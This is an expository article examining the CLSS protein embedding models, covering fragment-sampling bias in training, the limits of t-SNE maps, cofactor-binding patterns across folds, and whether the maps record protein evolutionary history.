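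A shared segment may or may not be older than the domains that contain it. It may have existed as a free peptide that grew into two domains, or evolution may have copied it from one finished domain into another. Kolodny and colleagues can't yet tell which happened in any given case. Protein engineers showed that copying is possible when they built a working barrel-shaped domain that includes a piece of a flavodoxin, a protein with a different fold.

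### A common ancestor for two enzyme groups

The most ambitious claim of this kind is that the P-loop NTPases and the Rossmann enzymes, which probably predate the last common ancestor of all living things, both descend from a short piece made of a strand, a helix and another strand (βαβ). Longo, Jabłońska and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *On the emergence of P-Loop NTPase and Rossmann enzymes*. Earlier, *An Ancient Fingerprint Indicates the Common Ancestry of Rossmann-Fold Enzymes Utilizing Different Ribose-Based Cofactors* had argued that the Rossmann enzymes descend from such a piece.

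In both Rossmann enzymes and P-loop NTPases, a glycine-rich loop between the first strand and the first helix binds phosphate. In Rossmann enzymes, an aspartate (an acidic residue) at the tip of the second strand also holds a sugar. P-loop NTPases use an aspartate to hold a metal ion, but it usually sits on a later strand. Longo and colleagues looked for proteins that combine these features and found two. Tubulin, a Rossmann protein, uses the aspartate on its second strand to hold a metal ion, as P-loop NTPases do. HPr kinase, a bacterial P-loop enzyme, has its aspartate on the second strand, as Rossmann enzymes do. Its sequence matches segments of 57 Rossmann domains, and in 51 of them the match spans the βαβ piece.

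They also suggest how one piece could have grown into two folds. Adding a helix and a strand to its end gives the strand order of a Rossmann enzyme. Inserting a strand and a helix before the second strand gives the order of a P-loop NTPase and puts the aspartate on the third strand.

The sequence evidence is limited because every match involves HPr kinase, an outlier in its own group. Longo and colleagues write that they can't rule out that its resemblance to Rossmann enzymes arose independently, which would leave only the parallels in structure and function as evidence. A review of carbohydrate-processing enzymes, *Architecture, Function, Regulation, and Evolution of α-Glucans Metabolic Enzymes in Prokaryotes*, describes the origin of Rossmann-like folds as still under debate.

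Longo has since cast doubt on an even simpler hypothesis, that the ancestor was the phosphate-binding loop alone. Simulations in a study that Longo led with Lynn Kamerlin of Georgia Tech suggested that many other short motifs could bind phosphate just as well. In ELSI's *Protein problem* (2025), a press release about the study, Kamerlin calls the loop "probably an eroded molecular fossil". The study concerns the loop outside its protein, so it doesn't refute the hypothesis of a longer βαβ ancestor, but it suggests that the best-preserved piece of a protein may not be the original one.

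### Ancestry or convergence?

Segments can also resemble each other without a common ancestor, because a shape or function may favour particular residues. For example, an iron–sulfur cluster needs suitably spaced cysteines, so two unrelated proteins that bind one might evolve the same cysteine pattern.

Alva and colleagues tested whether similar shapes require similar sequences. For 36 of their 40 fragments, they found a segment of similar shape in another superfamily with no detectable sequence similarity. The correlation between similarity in shape and similarity in sequence was 0.38 among presumed relatives, but only 0.14 among presumed non-relatives. Shape alone therefore seems a poor explanation for the shared sequences.

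Alva and colleagues had treated similar shapes as confirmation of ancestry and discarded matches without them. Kolodny and colleagues used differences in shape as evidence instead. In 61% of their pairs, the two versions of the theme differ in shape by more than 6 ångströms, so a common shape can't have caused the common sequence. A difference in shape could also mean that a match is spurious. By HHsearch's statistics, spurious matches should be rare, since the cut-off allowed one chance match per thousand searches, or about 13 for all the themes. But those statistics ignore any limits that folding places on sequences. Kolodny and colleagues conclude that most of the similarities are real, but they don't vouch for any particular one.

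### Cutting fragments for training

To train CLSS-sub, the program cut a random fragment from each domain's sequence and paired it with the structure of the whole domain. The loss was the same as for full sequences. The package page, *CLSS*, describes the aim as encoding "contextual compatibility", or which structures a fragment could be part of. There was some reason to think this could work, because programs of the 1990s could already detect, to a degree, whether a sequence suited a much larger structure.

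For a domain of *L* residues and a minimum fragment length of *m*, the program draws a starting position *s*, counted from 0, and then a length *l*:

*s* from 0 to *L* − *m*, then *l* from *m* to *L* − *s*.

All values in each range are equally likely. (The article prints both upper limits one higher, presumably because many programming functions exclude the upper limit. Otherwise some fragments would run past the end of the domain.)

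With 100 residues and the package page's minimum of 10, there are 91 possible starts. A fragment that starts at the first residue can have any length from 10 to 100, but one that starts at residue 91 must have exactly 10. Late starts therefore produce many short fragments:

| Fragment length | Share of fragments |
|---|---|
| 10–19 residues | 35% |
| 20–60 residues | 53% |
| 61–99 residues | 12% |
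| 100 residues (whole domain) | 0.01% |

The average length is *L*/4 + 3*m*/4, which is 32.5 residues here. For a domain of 300 residues it would be 82.5.

The method also favours the end of the chain over the beginning. About 45% of fragments lie entirely in the second half of the domain and only 12% entirely in the first half. The chance that a fragment includes a given residue varies accordingly:

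| Residue | Fragments that include it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 15 | 16% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 67 | 47% |
| 86 | 40% |
| 100 | 6% |

Residues 15 and 86 are equally far from the two ends, yet the model trains on residue 86 about two and a half times as often. This is unfortunate for the βαβ hypothesis, because the phosphate-binding loop of both enzyme groups is near the start of the domain. Drawing the fragment length first and then choosing evenly among the starts that fit would treat both ends alike. Comparing test fragments from the starts and ends of domains would show whether the imbalance does any harm.

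### The cost of learning fragments

Yanai and colleagues trained models with minimum fragment lengths of 1, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 residues, and one on whole sequences only. In a 100-residue domain, raising the minimum from 1 to 30 increases the average fragment length from about 26 residues to about 48.

Training with a shorter minimum fragment length brought fragments much closer to the structures and full sequences of their parent domains, but moved full sequences and structures slightly apart. As the minimum rose, the neighbours of full sequences agreed more with the neighbours of structures. Agreement was highest in the model trained without fragments, which also put fragments farthest from their parents. No setting was best for both fragments and full sequences, so the researchers kept two models.

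CLSS-sub may do worse than CLSS-full on whole domains because its training included very few of them. A 100-residue domain has a 1 in 8,281 chance of being drawn whole, so if the program draws a new fragment in each of the 80 epochs, only about one such domain in a hundred is ever shown in full. Another likely reason is that a short fragment often fits several structures, which limits how precisely the model can learn to match it.

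If the lack of whole sequences is the main cause, a simple remedy would be to train on both fragments and full sequences, using the full sequence in, say, half of the draws. Yanai and colleagues don't list a model trained this way. For now, CLSS-full is the better choice for whole domains and CLSS-sub for fragments. Researchers can't look up a CLSS-sub fragment among CLSS-full structures, because the two models were trained separately and have different embedding spaces. They would have to embed the structures again with CLSS-sub.

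### Results for 20 to 60 residues

All the models received the same test fragments, one from each domain in the ECOD and CATH sets. CLSS-sub's map of the fragments broadly resembles the maps of full sequences and structures, and fragments from the same architecture tend to lie together. Fragments also lie farther apart as the smallest group they share in the curators' hierarchy becomes broader.

In CLSS-full, ESM3, ProstT5 and ProTrek, the fragments occupy a separate region of the map and form convoluted patterns. The distances among the fragments also don't recover the hierarchy. This is stronger evidence of failure than the separate region, which would be weak evidence on its own, as with ProTrek's separate clouds.

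CLSS-full's failure is the most informative because it has the same design and training domains as CLSS-sub. The main difference is that CLSS-sub trained on fragments and CLSS-full on whole sequences, so the fragment training almost certainly produced CLSS-sub's ability to place fragments. The other three models were built for longer inputs, and their poor results are weak evidence of how well they could do with similar training. Yanai and colleagues don't compare CLSS-sub with an ordinary sequence search, the method biologists originally used to find the shared segments.

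### Fragments that land in the wrong place

Even CLSS-sub puts some fragments far from their parent domains. Many of these come from architectures that contain both helices and strands, mainly the α/β three-layered sandwiches, the α/β barrels and a mixed group of α+β and α/β domains. Two other α+β architectures show the same problem to a lesser extent.

Yanai and colleagues suggest that α/β folds share many similar fragments, so a short fragment is little evidence of what the domain around it is like. This fits well with the findings of Kolodny and colleagues on shared segments, or "bridging themes". The three-layered sandwiches include the Rossmann enzymes, P-loop NTPases and flavodoxins, and bridging themes connect all three with each other and with the barrels. A βαβ fragment from any of these groups could plausibly belong to another.

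Domain size may also contribute. A typical α/β barrel has about 250 residues, so a 40-residue fragment covers 16% of it but would cover two thirds of a 60-residue domain. Comparing fragments that cover the same share of their domains would separate the two effects. If Yanai and colleagues are right, the misplaced fragments should also land mainly among other α/β folds with similar segments. The article's main text reports how far fragments land from their parent domains, but not which domains they land near.

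### Finding the parent or finding the ancestor?

CLSS-sub could produce most of these results just by recognising which domain, or which family, a fragment came from. If every fragment lies near its parent, the distances between fragments will follow the hierarchy because the distances between their parents do. Recognising the parent is easier than it sounds, because nearly every stretch of 20 residues is unique to one domain and its close relatives. There are about 10<sup>26</sup> possible sequences of that length, and a million domains contain only some hundreds of millions of such stretches. Many of the test domains were probably in the training data, so the model may have been trained on dozens of fragments from each.

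The training rewards this kind of recognition. The two versions of a bridging theme, an ancient segment shared by two domains, typically differ at 70% of positions. That is enough for the network to tell them apart, so the loss favours placing each version near its own parent domain. If the versions were indistinguishable, the best position would be between the two parents' structures. Any trace of their common origin would survive only because the network tends to give similar sequences similar vectors.

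The 525 bridging themes could be used to look directly for that trace. They average 49 residues, which is within the range CLSS-sub handles. Researchers could cut each theme out of both its domains, embed the two pieces, and measure the distance between them. They could then compare that distance with the distance between other pieces of the same two domains that have the same lengths and a similar mix of helices and strands. If CLSS-sub only identifies the parent domains, the themes should be no closer together than the comparison pieces. If the themes are consistently closer, the model has retained a similarity that the whole domains don't share.

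Fragments could still be close because they have similar shapes rather than shared ancestry, particularly in a model trained to match sequences with structures. Alva and colleagues' data would help test this, because they include segments with similar shapes but unrelated sequences. A model that is sensitive to ancestry should place these segments farther apart than presumed relatives with equally similar shapes. The bridging themes that fold differently in their two domains allow the reverse test. If the model places the two versions of such a theme close together, similar shape can't be the reason.

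The engineered barrel would be a useful positive control, because its history is known rather than inferred. CLSS-sub should place the borrowed piece near the flavodoxins and the rest near the barrels. All of these tests would be more convincing if the researchers first retrained the model without one of the two X-groups in each comparison, so that it couldn't place a fragment by having memorized its parent.

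Passing these tests would show that CLSS-sub detects the relationships that HHsearch already finds. To add evidence about early evolution, it would have to suggest links that sequence searches miss, which biologists would then need to confirm independently. Kolodny and colleagues propose two kinds of experiment that could help. Showing that an isolated segment still binds its metal or other partner, even weakly, would make it more plausible that the segment once existed as a free peptide. Grafting the segment into a different domain would test whether evolution could have copied it there.

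## What does the map show about what proteins bind?

Yanai and colleagues coloured each domain on the map according to the molecules it binds. Domains that bind organic cofactors, the small helper molecules that many enzymes need, gathered mostly on one side, among folds that mix helices and strands. The researchers conclude that cofactor use "approximately bisects" the protein universe. The pattern is probably real, and biologists already knew its outline, but the researchers don't quantify the split in the article's main text.

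A cofactor does chemistry that the 20 amino acids do badly or not at all. *Functional Classification of Genome-Scale Metabolic Networks* gives two examples. ATP donates a phosphate group to another molecule and becomes ADP, and NAD picks up a pair of electrons and becomes NADH. Cells restore and reuse both, so a few cofactors serve a very large number of reactions.

### Deciding what a domain binds

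The colours come from experimental structures, which often include other molecules attached to the protein. ECOD's data file lists the molecules, called ligands, that come within 4 ångströms of each domain, slightly more than the distance at which two unbonded atoms touch. Yanai and colleagues took the metals and organic cofactors from this list. They counted related forms of a cofactor as one, so they grouped coenzyme A with acetyl-CoA, and ATP with ADP and an imitation of ATP that crystallographers use because enzymes can't break it down. For DNA and RNA, they downloaded the full protein files and checked whether any atom of the domain was within 4 ångströms of the nucleic acid.

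This method can produce both false positives and false negatives. A cofactor wedged between two domains counts for both, even if only one of them holds it. A metal ion may come from the salt solution in which the crystal grew and have no role in the cell. Many proteins lose their cofactor during purification, or are never mixed with the DNA they bind, so a domain without a colour may still bind something. The researchers also gave each domain only one colour for each type of ligand, but fewer than 5% of the ligand-binding domains had two or more ligands of the same type.

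Even the list of cofactors involves a choice. Haem, for instance, is an organic ring with an iron atom in the middle, so it could count as a cofactor, a metal or both. Many all-α domains, including myoglobin, bind haem, so the number of cofactor-binding domains in that class depends on how haem is classified.

### Flattening 32 dimensions

To draw CLSS's 32-dimensional space on a page, Yanai and colleagues used t-SNE with a perplexity of 30 and 1,000 iterations.

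The program starts by turning the distances around each domain into weights that add up to 1. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, give the weight of domain *j* as seen from domain *i* as

*p*<sub>*j*|*i*</sub> = exp(−*d*<sub>*ij*</sub>² / 2σ<sub>*i*</sub>²) / Σ<sub>*k*≠*i*</sub> exp(−*d*<sub>*ik*</sub>² / 2σ<sub>*i*</sub>²),

where *d*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the distance between the two domains in the original space and σ<sub>*i*</sub> sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The program chooses σ<sub>*i*</sub> for each domain so that the weights have the requested perplexity. A perplexity of 30 means that they are as spread out as equal weights on 30 neighbours would be. The program then lays the points out on the page and gives each pair a second weight, proportional to 1/(1 + *D*²), where *D* is their distance on the page. In every iteration it moves the points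 slightly to bring the two sets of weights closer together. Neighbours attract each other, and all points repel each other.

Suppose that 2σ² is 0.2 for one domain, and that its dot products with three others are 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05. The squared distances to those three are 0.1, 1.0 and 1.9, so the second gets about 1/90 of the first one's weight and the third gets about 1/8,100. Both weights are so small that placing the third domain farther away than the second barely improves the fit, even though the second is moderately similar to the starting domain and the third hardly at all. A t-SNE picture therefore keeps near neighbours near but is unreliable about everything beyond them.

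Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) showed the consequences on simple data in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, t-SNE drew them at about the same size. When one pair of clusters was five times as far apart as another pair, a low perplexity made all three clusters look equally spaced. A perplexity of 50 recovered the true spacing for clusters of 50 points, but none of the values they tried recovered it for clusters of 200. The binding map has far more points than these examples and uses a perplexity of 30. Its overall layout may also depend on the points' starting positions, which the CLSS paper doesn't mention. Left and right have no meaning on the map, because a rotated version would fit the data equally well.

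A t-SNE picture can also make a faint division look sharp. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, point out that adding the same number to every squared distance leaves the picture unchanged, because the added number cancels from the top and bottom of the formula. Adding 10 to the squared distances in the example gives 10.1, 11.0 and 11.9. The third domain was 4.4 times as far away as the first and is now only 9% farther, yet t-SNE would draw the same map. They proved that a perfectly clustered picture can come from data with almost no separation between the clusters.

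Their most extreme cases can't occur in CLSS, because they need nearly as many dimensions as points, and CLSS has tens of thousands of points in 32 dimensions. Li and Mossel showed that when points are spread evenly over a sphere of very many dimensions, the layout that t-SNE scores as best squeezes almost all of them into one spot. That result doesn't apply to CLSS either, because its points are clustered on their sphere, and 32 dimensions is not many by the standards of the proof. Milder distortions are still likely.

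In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier evaluations to establish which tasks t-SNE suits. They recommend it for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for judging the distance between clusters, their density, or the separation between coloured classes. t-SNE shows fairly well how much two classes mix, but exaggerates the gap between them. Yanai and colleagues warn that flattening may distort relationships, and suggest trying other perplexities or UMAP, a similar method. Other perplexities would be a useful check, but UMAP would be less useful because Jeon and colleagues found that it has much the same weaknesses. For judging separation, they recommend older methods such as principal component analysis.

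### Cofactors, nucleic acids and metals

The binding map shows the sequence embeddings of a thinned set of ECOD domains. Cofactors are very common among its α/β and α+β domains, much less common among helix-rich domains, and very rare among strand-rich ones. Most of the coloured points are therefore towards the lower right, and the upper left has almost none.

DNA and RNA binding is also confined to certain regions, though these match the structural classes less closely. They are mostly separate from the cofactor regions but overlap with them in places, for example among the P-loop NTPases and Rossmann enzymes. Yanai and colleagues infer that binding a cofactor and binding a nucleic acid favour different kinds of folds. This seems plausible, but how researchers obtain the structures may add to the contrast. For instance, ribosome structures include RNA, so nearly every protein in them counts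 as binding RNA, while structural biologists often solve gene-regulating proteins without their DNA.

Metals are scattered over almost the whole map. Some of the scatter may be noise, because a bound metal ion is usually about 2 ångströms from the atoms that hold it, and a cut-off of 4 ångströms also includes ions that are nearby but not bound. The exceptions fit known biochemistry. Magnesium is common among the P-loop NTPases, which hold a magnesium ion in the active site, and copper is common among the cupredoxins, a family of copper proteins. These cases serve as positive controls, because a useful method should find them.

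Zinc is concentrated in a cluster of domains that ECOD describes as having few helices or strands. These domains are often too small to have much of an oily core, and a zinc ion can hold the chain together instead. A second cluster nearby on the map has the same architecture but no strong link to zinc. Yanai and colleagues suggest that CLSS grouped both clusters by their lack of helices and strands, then separated them by features connected with zinc. The separation is credible because t-SNE is good at showing clusters. The closeness of the two clusters is less certain, and the researchers could check it by measuring the distance in 32 dimensions.

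### Is the protein universe bisected?

"Bisects" could mean that most cofactor-binding domains are on one side, that most domains on that side bind a cofactor, or that a domain's side is a good guide to whether it binds one. These can come apart. Here is an invented count for a map divided into equal halves:

| | Binds a cofactor | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed helices and strands | 300 | 700 |
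| All-α and all-β | 60 | 940 |

In this example, 83% of the cofactor-binding domains are in the first half, where binding is five times as common as in the second. But 70% of the domains in the first half bind no cofactor, so the best guess for any single domain is still that it doesn't. Knowing which half a domain is in removes only 11% of the uncertainty about whether it binds one, even though most readers would see a striking split on the coloured map. The real counts may be more or less uneven than these. The size of each half on the page is no guide either, because t-SNE expands crowded regions and shrinks sparse ones.

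A more serious difficulty is that the domains aren't independent. If an ancestral protein bound NAD, hundreds of its descendants may bind it too, and counting each one as separate evidence that α/β folds favour cofactors would overstate the evidence. Thinning the database removes close relatives but leaves distant ones. In the invented example, suppose that 200 of the 300 cofactor-binding domains in the first half belong to the Rossmann enzymes and P-loop NTPases. Without those 200, the rate in that half falls from 30% to 12.5%, only about twice the rate in the other half. Such dependence on a few groups is quite possible. Medvedev and co-workers, whom Yanai and colleagues cite, call Rossmann-like proteins "a fifth of the protein world" in the title of a 2021 paper.

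A better test would use the original 32 dimensions instead of the picture. For each domain, a program could find the nearest neighbours from other H-groups and count how many share its status as a cofactor binder or non-binder. It could then repeat the count many times after shuffling the labels between whole H-groups, so that relatives keep the same label. If the real count were far above the shuffled ones, cofactor binding would be related to position on the map for reasons beyond inheritance within a group.

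The test should also compare CLSS with a table giving the share of cofactor-binding domains in each ECOD class. CLSS places domains of the same class together, and the cofactor pattern follows class closely, so the table might show the same split. CLSS would add something if a domain's neighbours predicted cofactor binding better than its class does. Even then, some of the improvement might come from ESM3, which CLSS's sequence tower learned from and whose training data included descriptions of protein function.

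### Solved structures are a biased sample

Only experimental structures can include ligands, because AlphaFold 2 predicts the protein alone. *ECOD*, an article about adding predicted structures to the database, reports that 3,632 families have a predicted structure as their representative because no experimental one was available. The method therefore cannot find ligands for families like these.

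Sampling bias could create a split only if it affected some folds more than others, and there are reasons to think it does. Biochemists have studied metabolic enzymes for a century and usually know which cofactor to add to the crystal. They are less likely to try one with a protein of unknown function. Domain size may also matter, because many all-β domains are much smaller than an α/β barrel, and a larger domain has more surface that can come within 4 ångströms of something. Comparing only domains of similar size would show how much size contributes.

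But these biases probably can't explain the whole pattern. Structural biologists have solved thousands of all-β domains, so if cofactor binding were common among them, more examples should have turned up. Other evidence also supports the pattern. Yanai and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had noted how common α/β folds are in metabolism, and present the map as a way to show this more clearly. *Protein folds and catalytic strategies at the origin of biological CO2 fixation* examined the acetyl-CoA pathway, an ancient route that relies heavily on metals and cofactors to turn carbon dioxide into organic molecules. Three folds, all combining helices and strands, account for half of the fold occurrences in the pathway, and 24 others make up the rest.

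### Chemistry or history?

Yanai and colleagues offer two explanations for the cofactor pattern and develop the chemical one further. Many cofactors contain phosphate, which is negatively charged. The start of an α-helix has a slight positive charge and several N–H groups with no hydrogen-bonding partner inside the helix, so it attracts phosphate, and the loop just before the helix can wrap around it. α/β folds often bring several such loops together along one edge of the sheet, which forms a ready-made pocket.

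However, all-α domains also have helix starts, so the explanation must depend on how α/β folds arrange them. In simulations by Longo and Kamerlin, many short motifs bound phosphate about as well as the famous loop, which is also evidence against attributing too much to that loop. DNA and RNA are full of phosphate, but the domains that bind them are mostly elsewhere on the map, perhaps because a pocket that suits the end of an ATP molecule doesn't suit a long double helix.

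Another possible explanation is that α/β proteins were among the first to form, when cofactors were already available, and their descendants kept using them. *Insertions and deletions mediated functional divergence of Rossmann fold enzymes* (Toledo-Patiño, Pascarelli and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothesis about where those cofactors came from. Some of them, including ATP and NAD, contain the same kind of building block as RNA, and may be left over from a time when RNA did the work that proteins do now. If Longo and colleagues are also right that P-loop NTPases and Rossmann enzymes, the two largest cofactor-binding groups, grew from one βαβ fragment, phosphate binding could have arisen just once for both groups.

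Biologists can't easily choose between these explanations because inheritance and convergence are hard to tell apart this far back in evolution. *On the emergence of metabolism* notes that no measure of similarity between folds is grounded in evolutionary theory the way the molecular clock for sequences is.

### The order in which enzymes appeared

A second study involving Longo, *The history of enzyme evolution embedded in metabolism* by Corlett, Smith and colleagues, used the way modern metabolic reactions depend on each other to try to work out the order in which enzyme folds emerged. It appeared online in PNAS on 11 August 2026.

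The researchers adapted a method called network expansion, which starts with a few simple compounds and adds every reaction whose ingredients are all available. The products can then be used in further reactions, and the process repeats until nothing more can be added. For example, the first round might add a reaction that makes C from compounds A and B. A reaction that uses ATP to turn C into D can't be added until the network contains ATP. In the version for enzymes, called enzyme-gated network expansion, new folds make new reactions possible. According to ELSI's *New model uses metabolic reactions to predict the structures and functions* (2026), the data covered 4,294 metabolites, 7,678 reactions and 396 folds.

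The earliest enzymes in the reconstruction were mostly α/β, and all-α enzymes tended to come later. When oxygen from photosynthesis made new reactions possible, metabolism expanded mainly by adapting existing folds. If evolution usually reuses old folds, an early link between α/β folds and cofactors could have lasted for billions of years, as the historical explanation requires.

But the study doesn't show that history caused the link between α/β proteins and cofactors. Corlett and colleagues write that α/β proteins probably came early because of their strong association with cofactors, whereas the historical explanation is that they use cofactors because they came early. The association is also built into the data, since the network consists of modern reactions, the cofactors they need and the folds that catalyse them. A fold that works with widely used cofactors today can make many reactions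 possible as soon as those cofactors exist, so the method would tend to place it early. The researchers' explanation has also changed. The abstract of the 2025 preprint, also titled *The history of enzyme evolution embedded in metabolism*, attributed the early dominance of α/β domains to "high discoverability" and functional potential. In ELSI's release, Longo suggests that it may relate to a special ability to bind phosphate, which is the chemical explanation.

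The early date itself has better support. Corlett and colleagues found that their order broadly agrees with how widely each enzyme occurs among bacteria and archaea, a rough guide to its age. *The Natural History of Biocatalytic Mechanisms* (Nath, Mitchell and Caetano-Anollés, 2014) cited earlier work that compared which domains occur in which organisms and found that α/β was probably the oldest design. But an early origin fits both explanations, because the folds best suited to cofactors may have been the first to succeed.

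If age alone explained why older classes have more cofactors, the all-α domains, which appeared late, should have the fewest, but on the CLSS map the all-β domains do. However, Corlett's team looked only at metabolic folds, while the map also includes the many all-β domains that work in immunity or cell adhesion and don't need a cofactor.

Counting how often separate lineages began to use cofactors would be a more decisive test. If chemistry is the cause, α/β lineages should have gained cofactors more often than all-β lineages of the same age, even in recent times. If the cause is an early accident, the difference should be concentrated in the oldest lineages. The ages would have to be estimated from how widely each lineage occurs among living organisms, because ages estimated from the metabolic network depend on which cofactors the enzymes use.

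## Does the map record billions of years of evolution?

CLSS maps how much known proteins resemble each other. Much of that resemblance comes from shared ancestry, so the map contains evidence about evolution, but it doesn't record when proteins diverged, in what order or from what. News coverage in September 2026 presented CLSS as a map of billions of years of protein evolution, while Yanai and colleagues, in their summary for general readers, call the results "holistic maps of protein similarity". According to 何, Longo described it as an exciting possibility that large-scale evolutionary patterns could be found on the maps, which suggests that most of this work is still to come.

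CLSS's training data included no dates, family trees or ancestral sequences. Nearly all the domains it was trained on come from organisms that live now or did until recently, and a domain that looks primitive has been evolving for as long as any other. The map also can't show which of two shapes came first, because the distance between them is the same in both directions. Yanai and colleagues cite a method that does try to infer direction, "evolutionary velocity", which Hie, Yang and Kim published in 2022. It links similar sequences in a network and points each link towards the sequence to which a protein language model gives the higher probability. CLSS outputs positions, not probabilities, so its embeddings alone wouldn't be enough for this method.

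### Resemblance without a common ancestor

The Sm-like proteins are a clear case of shared ancestry that sequences alone barely reveal. *Lessons from making the Structural Classification of Proteins (SCOP)* describes them as partly open barrels of strands that join in rings of seven and serve as platforms for binding RNA and other proteins. Members of the family match at only 10% to 30% of about 65 positions, yet all have very similar structures. The best-preserved parts of the sequence are two glycines that help the barrel curve. The combination of the barrel, the ring and the glycines makes a strong case for common descent.

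The Sm-like proteins also show why similarity is a poor guide to age. A subunit that changed shape would no longer fit the ring, so natural selection has kept the barrel nearly constant. Two members can therefore look alike even if their lineages separated long ago.

Convergent evolution can make proteins resemble each other without a shared ancestor. The digestive enzyme chymotrypsin and the bacterial enzyme subtilisin both cut proteins with the same three residues in nearly the same arrangement, but they have unrelated sequences and different folds. *Molecular function limits divergent protein evolution on planetary timescales* (2019) notes many such cases of unrelated proteins performing the same function. CLSS should separate this pair easily, because only the active sites are alike and the model averages over whole domains.

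*Linking Fold, Function and Phylogeny* (2008) explains that convergence of the whole shape is harder to detect because it can look just like very distant kinship. Biologists can seldom be certain which is true of natural proteins, but they can rule out kinship for a protein designed from scratch. One such protein, an α/β barrel made in 2016, has a structure that closely resembles those of natural barrels. CLSS would presumably place it among them, although it shares no ancestor with them.

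### The case for reading the map as history

The best argument for an evolutionary reading is that structure changes more slowly than sequence. *Studying the Deep Evolution of Viruses in the Era of AI* uses Foldseek's alphabet of 20 structural letters to compare the two rates in E1, a surface protein of the hepatitis C virus and its relatives. On a fixed family tree, the structural letters changed at about a quarter of the rate of the amino acids. The review also cites an earlier estimate, based on distances between atoms, that structure evolves three to ten times more slowly than sequence.

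A simple model shows how much further back a slower rate can reach. If all 20 letters are equally common and every change is equally likely, the expected share of positions at which two related proteins still match is

match = 1/20 + (19/20) e<sup>−20*d*/19</sup>,

where *d* is the average number of substitutions per position that separate them. With structural letters changing at a quarter of the rate, the formula gives:

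| Substitutions per position | Matching amino acids | Matching structural letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 78% |
| 2 | 17% | 61% |
| 4 | 6% | 38% |
| 8 | 5% | 17% |

Unrelated proteins would match at 5% of positions by chance. After four substitutions per position, the sequences are almost indistinguishable from unrelated ones, while the structures still have much in common. In real proteins, positions change at very different rates, so some sequence signal lasts longer. Structure doesn't change at a steady rate either. In E1, the membrane-crossing helices have barely changed, while the exposed parts vary considerably.

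Many evolutionary relationships between proteins probably remain undiscovered. *Improved global protein homolog detection with major gains in function identification* (2023) cites work by Weisman and co-workers on genes that biologists had thought were unique to one lineage. Most of these genes had relatives in other lineages, but sequence searches had missed them because they can't distinguish a match to a fast-evolving gene from a random match. A model that also uses structure might find some of these relatives.

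CLSS's distances also follow the levels of ECOD, a classification based on ancestry. Yanai and colleagues reason that if the map reproduces known similarities without being trained on the labels, its other distances are probably reasonable too. But ECOD's curators work from the same kinds of data as CLSS, so the agreement isn't independent evidence about the past. The reasoning is also weakest for lineages that the curators couldn't connect, where it would be most useful. Most documented similarities are between fairly recognisable relatives, and reproducing those is little evidence that the distances between unconnected lineages are accurate.

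When the map places two domains close together but the database doesn't list them as related, the curators may have missed a relationship, the domains may have evolved similar shapes independently, or CLSS may have misplaced one of them. A biologist could narrow this down by looking for similarities that the shared shape doesn't require, such as an unusual residue in the same place or a matching segment that a sensitive sequence search can detect. The map helps biologists choose which of a vast number of pairs to examine.

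### From "transitional forms" to "similarity"

Besides the claim about links between separate lineages, the researchers dropped two others between the preprint and the journal. In the preprint's abstract, Yanai and colleagues wrote that CLSS "refines expert knowledge" of protein space and "highlights transitional forms that resist hierarchical classification". In the PNAS abstract, they write that the embeddings "recapitulate" the knowledge in ECOD and CATH, and they no longer mention transitional forms. "Recapitulate" is a weaker claim than "refines", because a model can reproduce what experts already knew without finding anything new.

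Yanai and colleagues didn't abandon the idea entirely. They write in the discussion that disagreements with the classifications "could highlight" connections between folds and possible cases of diverging structure, and they put their examples in the supplement. As a way to generate hypotheses, this is easier to defend than the preprint's wording.

A domain's position between two groups on the map isn't enough to establish that it is a "transitional form", meaning a stage in the evolution of one fold into another. The domain could instead be a hybrid, formed when a piece from one group fused with a piece from the other. CLSS averages over residues, so a hybrid would probably land between its two sources, even though it formed after both. A small domain with few distinctive features might land there too. To show that a form was transitional, biologists would need evidence of the order of events,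 such as a family tree that places the form on the branch between the two folds.

### Neighbours and relatives

Even if every domain on the map shared one ancestor, a domain's nearest neighbour might not be its closest relative, because some lineages change faster than others. Suppose domains A and B descend from one ancestral domain and C from another, and the two ancestors differ by one unit of change. Since then, A and C have each changed by one unit and B has changed by six. A is then three units from C and seven from B, so its nearest neighbour is C, although its closest relative is B.

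Programs that build family trees can handle this by comparing several distances at once. Four domains can form pairs in three ways. If the distances add up along the branches of a tree, the correct pairing has the smallest total, and the other two totals are equal:

| Pairing | Distances along the tree | Total | Total after squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 7 + 7 | 14 | 3.01 |
| A with C, B with D | 3 + 13 | 16 | 2.75 |
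| A with D, B with C | 8 + 8 | 16 | 3.19 |

The last column shows how an upper limit on distances can produce the wrong tree. Two points on CLSS's sphere can never be more than 2 apart, however much their sequences and structures have changed. To imitate this, the column replaces each distance *d* with 2(1 − e<sup>−*d*/5</sup>), which levels off at 2. The wrong pairing now has the smallest total, so a tree-building program would group the two slow lineages together and the two fast ones together.

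The squeezing formula is made up, and nobody knows how closely CLSS's distances resemble it. But nothing in the contrastive loss makes distances add up along branches. Training also pushes relatives apart when they appear in the same batch, so members of a large family may be farther apart than members of a small family that diverged equally long ago. Ordinary tree-building programs use a model of how sequences change to correct for lost signal, and Yanai and colleagues don't describe a comparable correction for CLSS.

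### Models with a sense of time

PEINT (Protein Evolution IN Time), a model from the University of California, Berkeley, is built to represent change over time. It takes a protein sequence and an amount of evolutionary time, and produces a sequence that could have evolved from the first one in that time. Koehl, Prillo and colleagues described it in *A general framework for modelling realistic protein evolution in time*, published in *Nature* on 2 December 2026.

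Older models of sequence evolution usually treat each position separately. For a starting sequence *x*, a descendant *y* and a time *t*, they calculate

*P*(*y* | *x*, *t*) = Π<sub>*i*</sub> *P*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *t*),

so the fate of residue 50 doesn't depend on residue 80, even if the two touch in the folded protein. PEINT instead generates the descendant one residue at a time, using

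*P*(*y* | *x*, *t*) = Π<sub>*i*</sub> *P*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *x*, *t*).

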